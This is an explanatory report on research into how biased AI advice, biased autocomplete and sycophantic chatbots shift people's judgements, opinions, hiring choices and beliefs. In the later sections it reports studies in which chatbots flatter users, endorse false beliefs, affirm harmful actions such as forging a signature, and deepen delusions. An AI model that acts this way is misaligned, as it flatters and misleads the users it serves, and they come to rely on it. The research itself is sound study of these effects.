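| Correct labels | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
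| Random labels with a slight lean | 3 points | 50 points |

Trained on random labels, the network classified every array as "more sad". Amplification therefore varies with the data and the system, and is strongest where human judgements are noisy and the system must pick one answer. A system that reported a 53% probability of "more sad" would pass on the bias without amplifying it.

The network that learned from people's judgements was also slightly more accurate than they were, at 66% compared with 63%. A system can be more biased than its users and still be right more often, so people who deferred to this one had some reason to do so.

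### Human partners and false labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. New participants studied the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten on their own. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53.1%. The researchers then showed the new participants' answers to another 50 people, whose own first answers did not shift significantly.

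In two further versions, the researchers lied about the partner. They told one group that the network's answers came from another participant, and the other group that people's answers came from an AI.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
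| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had the most effect on whether people switched their answers, as they were roughly two to three times as likely to give way to a partner they believed to be an AI, whether or not it was one. The actual source of the answers mattered more for what people learned. But the network leaned about 15 points towards "more sad" and the human partners only about 5, so this does not show that people learn more from an AI than from an equally biased person.

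### Learning accuracy by the same route

People can also learn to judge better by working with a system. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched 100 moving dots and estimated what percentage were going from left to right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One always gave the correct figure, one gave figures about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made random errors of the same average size as the biased program's. Before seeing the program's answer, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to put on the program's.

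With the biased program, participants' estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they had worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy program did not significantly change their bias or their error. In follow-up experiments, each group of 50 people used only one program for five blocks, and the effects were larger and grew with practice. People who used the biased program developed a bias of 5.0 points, a fifth of the program's own, and those who used the accurate program cut their error by 3.6 points.

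Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures, both had influenced them equally. People are unlikely to correct for an influence they have not noticed.

In Glickman and Sharot's procedure, the program's answer was the only feedback people got on each trial. It therefore worked like an answer key, which was faulty when the program was biased. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes get other evidence that corrects the program's errors. For example, a homeowner who has picked up an assistant's overestimate of building costs will eventually see the roofer's bill. But a manager who rejects a job applicant never finds out how well that person would have done.

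*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people keep a system's bias after the system is gone. The researchers asked students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples, and it was right about all of them except the ten with 40% dark cells. The researchers then told the students that the AI had been disconnected and gave them 25 more samples.

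Students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples with 40% dark cells while the AI was advising them, and 19% after its advice stopped. Their error rate without the AI on samples with 60% dark cells was only 3%, so some of the bias persisted without the AI, at least for a few minutes. The bias did not clearly spread to new cases. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, these students chose the diagnosis that matched the AI's bias 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

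### Images of financial managers

Bias is easy to measure in judgements that have right answers, such as those about faces, dots and cells, but social judgements often have none. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the results, although only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. The researchers then showed people six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager.

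People chose the white man 32.4% of the time before they saw any generated images. They then looked at sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each, roughly as long as people look at a picture when scrolling on a phone, and afterwards chose the white man 38.2% of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

Nobody planted this system's bias for the experiment, and a brief look at its output changed people's answers. It is less clear that the new answers were worse. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, though they argue from population figures that the white man is not the correct default. Participants also knew that the images were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have taken the images as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

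### Writing with a biased assistant

A language model that helps people write can change their opinions as well as their text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

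*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without AI help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but got no suggestions.

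People who saw the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who saw the suggestions but accepted none.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not move. Most people who had seen the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards.

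Williams-Ceci offers three possible reasons why writing a view might persuade people more than reading it. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said one thing while believing another, which people can relieve by adjusting the belief. The second is self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly from what they have written. The third is biased scanning, in which writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, so those are the ones people remember when they are surveyed about their opinion.

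The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations. All three can explain the results for people who accepted no suggestions, if reading the suggestions still made their own sentences more one-sided. The comparison with the list doesn't isolate the act of writing either, because people saw the list before the essay but saw the suggestions while writing it, when they were looking for something to say. A simple test of biased scanning would be to ask people to list arguments for the other side before the survey. If the shift disappeared, the likely cause would be which arguments came to mind most easily.

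Warnings have worked better in other experiments. When Vicente and Matute told students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, their error rate on the samples it misdiagnosed was 13%, compared with 20% for students told that 80% were correct and 29% for students given no information. The groups differed most clearly in the second half of the assisted phase, and did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that people acquired, but in another, people with AI support still made more errors than people without it.

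One plausible reason for the difference is that students who doubted the AI could look at the cells. Someone writing about the death penalty has no such check, and has to read the suggestions even if they distrust them. Warnings can also reduce helpful influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which a chatbot challenged people's misconceptions. People led to see it as politically biased found it less persuasive, by about a third of a standard deviation.

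### Racial bias in hiring recommendations

Employers often keep a person in charge of hiring decisions so that someone can catch an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people catch it by asking 528 participants to screen applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable applicant therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

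Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations with no racial bias, a moderate bias or a severe one. The table gives the estimated percentage of rounds in which they picked two white men.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial bias | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white men | 75% | 70% |
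| Recommended only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white men | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only non-white men | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. In that condition, the AI favoured white men for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. They resisted the severe bias a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

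The applicants were equally qualified, which helps to explain why the effect is so large. Participants had no good reason to prefer one suitable applicant to another, so they lost nothing by following the AI, and the experiment does not show whether they would have passed over a clearly better applicant. But real shortlists contain many applicants who are almost equally qualified, and a consistent bias in choosing between them is still discrimination. The participants were also online volunteers, few of whom would have had a recruiter's experience or legal training. Because the no-AI round always came first, the experiment measured how far people follow a biased system but could not test whether they keep its bias when they later decide without it.

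People followed the recommendations in both directions. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found the same with gender. In its experiments, people assigned character traits to men and women after seeing an AI's suggestions. Suggestions that fitted stereotypes strengthened people's gender bias, and suggestions that challenged stereotypes reversed it.

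### Biases that nobody planted

Recent tests suggest that language models, which learn from human writing, share some human biases but not others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that all of them anchored on irrelevant numbers, as people do. But they reversed the framing effect. People tend to choose a safe option when a problem describes outcomes as gains and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses, but the models leaned the other way. Giving them more room to reason made no reliable difference to any of the biases. The study used only five test items for each bias, so the results may depend on the wording of a few questions.

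Studies disagree about whether better models anchor less. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering anchored less in a comparison of 11 models. Another study found that stronger GPT models still anchored even when researchers told them to ignore the number. The 2026 paper also cites an experiment in which GPT-5 broke the rule being tested in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

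Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, and it may be stronger in language models than in people. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found this difference, but points out that the study used just 13 pairs of scenarios and few families of models.

Some biases depend on how a question is laid out. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two other models that are now well behind the leading ones. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Prompts that cautioned against bias greatly reduced this tendency, but made the models slightly less accurate on tasks involving probability and decisions.

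A model with the opposite bias to its user's may move the user closer to the truth, while one with the same bias will make the error look confirmed. This makes anchoring a risk. If the homeowner mentions her £8,000 guess when she asks what a roof costs, the assistant's estimate may shift towards it, and she may mistake the result for an independent second opinion.

### How closely the test systems resemble real ones

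The biases in these experiments range from real to invented. Stable Diffusion was a real product with its own bias. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate bias on how often three real language models ranked white applicants ahead when comparing résumés, but they deliberately made their severe bias as extreme as possible. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told their models which side to take, and Vicente and Matute invented an AI that failed on every sample of one kind. The experiments with planted biases show what people do with a biased system, but tests of real systems are needed to show how biased those are.

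Such tests have found large biases in some models. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a résumé-screening simulation in which some systems discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. A University of Washington summary of their research reports that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. But these were general-purpose models in a simulation, and GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* notes that nobody knows how biased commercial screening products are.

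Everyday systems also produce biased text without being told to. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the example of Google's autocomplete, which completed the Spanish for "men need" with "to have sexual relations". An ordinary assistant is unlikely to push one side of the fracking debate in every sentence, as the experimental one did, so its effect on any single essay should be smaller. But people use real assistants for years, while most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and Glickman and Sharot found that the bias grew with exposure.

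### When everyone asks the same model

Users of a model can go wrong together even if it has no consistent bias, because they all receive the same mistake. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Adding up the errors gives a total variance of nσ² from the individuals and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

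variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With 100 people, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10σ when their errors are independent and about 0.55σ when ρ is 0.3. At that correlation, the average of 100 people is about as precise as the average of three independent people, and adding another thousand would barely improve it.

An ordinary amount of reliance can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose all 100 people consult the same assistant and move 40% of the way towards its estimate, which is the average weight of advice in experiments with human advisers. Suppose also that the assistant's typical error is as large as a person's and independent of everyone else's. The variance of each final estimate is 0.36σ² from the person's own error plus 0.16σ² from the assistant's, or 0.52σ² in total. Everyone shares the 0.16σ², so the correlation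 is 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31.

This reduces each person's typical error from σ to 0.72σ, but it raises the typical error of the group's average from 0.10σ to 0.40σ. The average would remain as accurate as before only if the assistant's typical error were less than a fifth of a person's.

This calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, which is rarely true. If those errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 people's estimates would have a typical error of 0.33σ without the assistant. An assistant with half a person's typical error would reduce that to 0.28σ, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. So a good assistant can make a crowd's average more accurate when people's errors are already correlated, but may make it less accurate when they are independent.

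Shared error also matters when nobody averages the judgements. If 20 employers judge applicants independently, an applicant whom one undervalues has a fair chance with another. But if they all follow the same screening model, one flaw in it can lead all 20 to reject her.

Loss of variety is harder to measure in writing and opinions than in numbers. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western. Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports experts' concern that language models are having the same effect on thought. The autocomplete experiments only partly support this concern, because the average opinion can shift without opinions becoming more alike. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction,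 they disagree as much as before, but if everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the same position, the spread of opinion shrinks by a fifth.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also uncertain. Spiro's study of Metaculus forecasters, for example, found no significant influence from language models, but it had little chance of detecting one. Much depends on whether an assistant gives everyone the same answer, because one that agrees with each user's existing view could push people's views further apart.

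## How an assistant that agrees strengthens existing beliefs

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. A sycophantic assistant pushes each user towards what they already think, whereas the biased systems described so far pushed all their users in the same direction. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could therefore both come away surer of their views. One likely cause of sycophancy is preference training, which adjusts a language model towards the answers raters prefer.

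An assistant is factually sycophantic when it endorses a false claim because the user believes it, such as that Nice is the capital of France. It is socially sycophantic when it affirms the user's actions, opinions or self-image without good reason. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that an assistant can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant answers that she did what was right for her, it rejects her claim but still affirms what she did.

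Factual sycophancy is easier to measure than social sycophancy because the claim has a right answer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers ask a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If the model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong when asked plainly and 45 wrong when the user's belief is added, the belief accounts for the 25 extra errors. Social sycophancy has no right answer to check against, so researchers have to compare the assistant with people, and the result depends on which people they choose.

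### How a question shapes the answer

People often reveal the answer they expect, which gives an assistant something to agree with. For example, a homeowner might ask, "£8,000 should be plenty for a new roof, shouldn't it?" *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. It also cites work by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

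An assistant giving advice can favour the user's view without saying anything false, by choosing which points to mention. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They sent each message to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in two versions, with the user leaning a different way in each. Their regression implies that the first replies mentioned about 31% of the considerations on the user's side and 20% of those on the other side. The paper's own figure, 23 percentage points, is larger than this gap because it adds together the shifts for the two leanings.

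Assistants also tend to accept the user's description of a problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy, found that models left the user's framing unchallenged in 88% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 60% for people. The gap was wider for validation, with models validating the user in 72% of replies and people in 22%.

The user's wording can affect a model's response even when the user states no view. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which changing the pronouns or tone in an account of a conflict could reverse a model's verdict. A user who gets a favourable verdict may not realise that telling the same story differently could have produced an unfavourable one.

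Search engines have a milder version of this problem. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and do not correct for the one-sided results. But a search engine can only select from existing pages, while an assistant can write new text to fit the user's view.

### Treating agreement as evidence

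Agreement is evidence for a claim only if the assistant is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false)

Suppose someone is 60% sure of a claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She thinks the assistant is three times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. When it agrees, her odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. She asks again, it agrees again, and her odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or 93%.

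If the assistant would agree whether or not she is right, the two chances are equal and their ratio is 1, so she should still be 60% sure however many times she asks. Even with an honest assistant, the step from 82% to 93% may be a mistake, because a second answer that uses the same reasoning as the first adds no new evidence.

Most assistants fall somewhere between fully honest and fully sycophantic. Suppose one agrees with 95% of users' true claims and 80% of their false ones. If a user is 60% confident in a claim, the assistant's agreement should raise her confidence only to 64%, but its disagreement should lower it to 27%. An objection from an assistant that usually agrees is therefore worth taking seriously.

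Batista and Griffiths extend this reasoning to an assistant that supplies examples. They imagine a person who forms a hypothesis from a little data and shares it with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its examples from the real world, while a sycophantic one draws examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. If the person mistakes the sycophantic chatbot for the unbiased one, she becomes more and more certain of her hypothesis, whether or not it is true. This can happen even if all the examples are genuine and she reasons from them perfectly, without any confirmation bias, because she is wrong about how the chatbot chose them.

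They also show that a population of such people learns nothing on average. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of a claim. Sixty tell the chatbot that the claim is true, 40 tell it that the claim is false, and each gets a long series of examples that support what they said. The 60 end up almost certain that the claim is true and the 40 almost certain that it is false, so the average belief is still 60%.

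This result assumes that people voice each view in proportion to how likely they think it is. If all 100 people instead told the chatbot the view they thought more likely, they would all become almost certain that the claim was true. The average would move a long way, even though the chatbot had still given them no information about whether it was.

### A number puzzle with a chatbot

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. People who suspected the rule was "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose sets that fitted it, such as 8-10-12. These sets also fitted the real rule, which was that the numbers had to increase, so people became surer of a rule that was too narrow.

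Batista and Griffiths adapted the puzzle to test their account. They recruited 557 people online and made the rule "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sets chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. After each of the three sets, they guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for four versions of the chatbot.

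| How the chatbot chose its sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot with no instructions about choosing its sets is the most like an ordinary assistant. It produced results statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who used it became more confident, but only about one in 17 found the rule.

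In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sets to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery did.

The experiment gives less clear evidence on whether contradiction helps. More people found the rule when the chatbot contradicted their guesses than when it confirmed them, but the difference was not statistically significant. More people also found it with the contradicting chatbot than with the ordinary one, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Random sets helped far more, perhaps because a set that contradicts one narrow guess can still fit another. The comparison between random sets and the ordinary chatbot was exploratory, and 16.1% of people who saw random sets gave no final confidence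 rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But even if 16.1% also gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule.

No group did the puzzle without a chatbot. Since Wason's participants chose confirming examples on their own, people working alone might have done just as badly. The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot is much less useful than an unbiased source of examples, but not that using one is worse than having no help.

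### Taking the user's side in a conflict

The number puzzle had a right answer and little personal importance, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied questions about how people should behave towards each other. They first tested 11 models and found that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models included versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama that are now well behind the leading systems.

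The "49%" almost certainly means percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. An increase of 48 percentage points would put the average model at about 87%, which fits The Decoder's reading of the published chart, where models are 38 to 55 points above the human rate. A relative increase of 48% would put the average at only 58%, too low to match the chart. The human rate was also zero in the researchers' second set of questions, so a relative increase there would be meaningless.

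One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

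These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit position. The typical model took a position in only 1,432 of its replies to harmful statements. It affirmed 47% of those, or about 10% of all the statements, which is still worrying.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the forum, without knowing how the forum had judged it. They read an AI reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with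 those who got critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

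The effects were smallest for real conflicts. People know more about their own disputes than a chatbot does, and have often made up their minds before they ask. But a change of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received sycophantic replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical replies.

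A friendly tone made no significant difference to either judgement. Nor did a label saying whether the reply came from a person or an AI, although people trusted the supposed human more. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. They often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the effect, though the researchers did not test this directly.

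Participants rated the replies that affirmed them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and reported 6% to 8% more trust in the chatbot's ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity. In the first experiment and the live chat, they also reported being 13% more willing to use it again. A company that judged its assistant by users' immediate reactions would therefore see sycophancy as an improvement.

The experiments compare an assistant that affirms with one that criticises, so they do not show how either changes a person's view compared with no conversation. The two groups may have differed because sycophantic replies made people surer of themselves, because critical replies made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiment with real conflicts also could not establish who was right. Some participants had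 presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would have made their judgement worse.

### Are forum verdicts a fair comparison?

*Science* later published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* accepts that the experiments show affirming replies have a causal effect, but raises questions about method and interpretation. According to an extract on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), one of these is about the use of highly rated online comments and expert responses as the human baseline.

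The forum is an unusual source of human judgement. Its members are strangers to the poster, they expect to give a verdict, and their votes determine which comments others see. The human affirmation rate is 0% because the researchers selected posts where the collective verdict went against the poster. Some members would have sided with the poster, and a close friend might have done so more often.

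In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with judgements from online crowdworkers. They say they don't know whether friends or relatives would differ more or less from the models.

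The choice of baseline affects the first part of the study more than the experiments. If friends affirmed 70% of the actions in general requests for advice, the models' excess would shrink from 48 points to about 17. But the experiments compared people who had received different AI replies, so the measured differences between them would be the same. The experiments used the forum's verdicts only to decide that the people in the imagined conflicts were in the wrong.

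A user might reasonably want either support or an impartial judgement, but can be misled by mistaking one for the other. Someone who knows that a friend always takes her side can discount the friend's agreement. If she thinks an assistant is impartial, she will treat its agreement as evidence that she is right.

### Political attitudes and everyday decisions

Sycophancy can also affect political views. Batista and Griffiths summarise a study by Rathje and colleagues, who found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and more often considered themselves better than average. They rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

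Those findings concern sycophantic chatbots, and standard ones may not have the same effect. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues tested how chatbots affect attitudes on four highly polarised political issues. The study found no effect from standard models, but explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic chatbots sometimes shifted attitudes. It is therefore better evidence of what a more sycophantic assistant could do than of what current assistants do to most users.

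Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or extra ones to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

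The ordinary chatbot tended to agree with participants and flatter them on all 30 decisions, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations. A chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

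With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, which was not a significant difference. Sycophancy therefore weakened the moderating effect, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not widen the gap. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it.

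The most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot told people things they had not considered. If 62% of its points supported their leaning, 38% did not, and an unfamiliar objection can change a decision more than another reason to do what they already wanted. The same could happen to the homeowner if the assistant calls £8,000 a sensible budget but adds that she may need to pay for scaffolding. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's errors on questions with right answers also fell by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. On other questions, a smaller gap between people's choices does not show that the choices were better.

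People also became surer that their final choice was right for them, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Their confidence in the side they had first favoured did not change significantly. So higher confidence after talking to an assistant does not always mean that the assistant has strengthened the user's original belief.

Participants in this experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points respectively on five-point scales. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared replies that affirmed people with replies that criticised them. People may like the amount of agreement they get from current assistants but find more of it unhelpful.

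The studies' results may also differ because they involved different kinds of decisions. Most people have no strong feelings about a hypothetical tax bill, and a chatbot can tell them how to work it out. In a quarrel with a sister, the most useful information is often her side of the story, which a chatbot knows only from the user. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions of identity or self-image.

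### Signs in real conversations

In everyday use, people choose their own topics and can keep talking for hours. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer conversations, so short experiments may understate it. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read users' private messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

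The classifiers looked for three ways a conversation could distort a person's judgement or behaviour. Reality distortion means leading someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government plot exists. Value judgement distortion means the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion means the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as writing the message that ends a relationship.

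| Type of distortion | Severe potential for it | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, which helps keep the overall rates low.

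Where there was potential for reality distortion, the assistant most often agreed with something the user already believed, and seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and the user could give only their own side. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built further claims on it. This resembles the process that Batista and Griffiths describe, though the study did not measure users' confidence.

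Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did those with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. People who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false, so they have no reason to complain. But the share was well below average where there were signs of actual value judgement or action distortion. Those signs often included regret, and some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me".

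Transcripts rarely show how an assistant affected the user. Sharma and colleagues could not see what people believed beforehand, whether they acted on the advice, or what they would have done without it. A person who sends an AI-drafted apology may be avoiding a difficult decision, or may only need help with the wording. The data also leave out harm that appears after the conversation ends, so the researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

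Classifier errors could make the figures too high. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but measuring such low rates requires greater precision. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

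The ratings are also limited because only some users give them, they apply to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more critical reply. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, people had started to confide in them more, or different people had started to leave ratings.

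### Reports of delusional spirals

In the most serious reported cases, people have developed delusions, or had existing ones deepen, during long exchanges with a chatbot. Some became convinced they had made a great discovery, and others that they were under surveillance. Cheng and colleagues note that sycophancy has been linked to delusions, self-harm and suicide in high-profile incidents.

Individual cases show that a chatbot can agree with a delusion for a long time, but they cannot establish that it caused the delusion. Someone who is already becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more, and may tell it things that a friend or relative would have challenged. The chatbot could have started the delusion, made it worse or merely recorded it. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on possible mechanisms, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when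 chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This could mean that endorsement keeps people talking, or that people with the strongest delusions talk the most and get the most endorsement.

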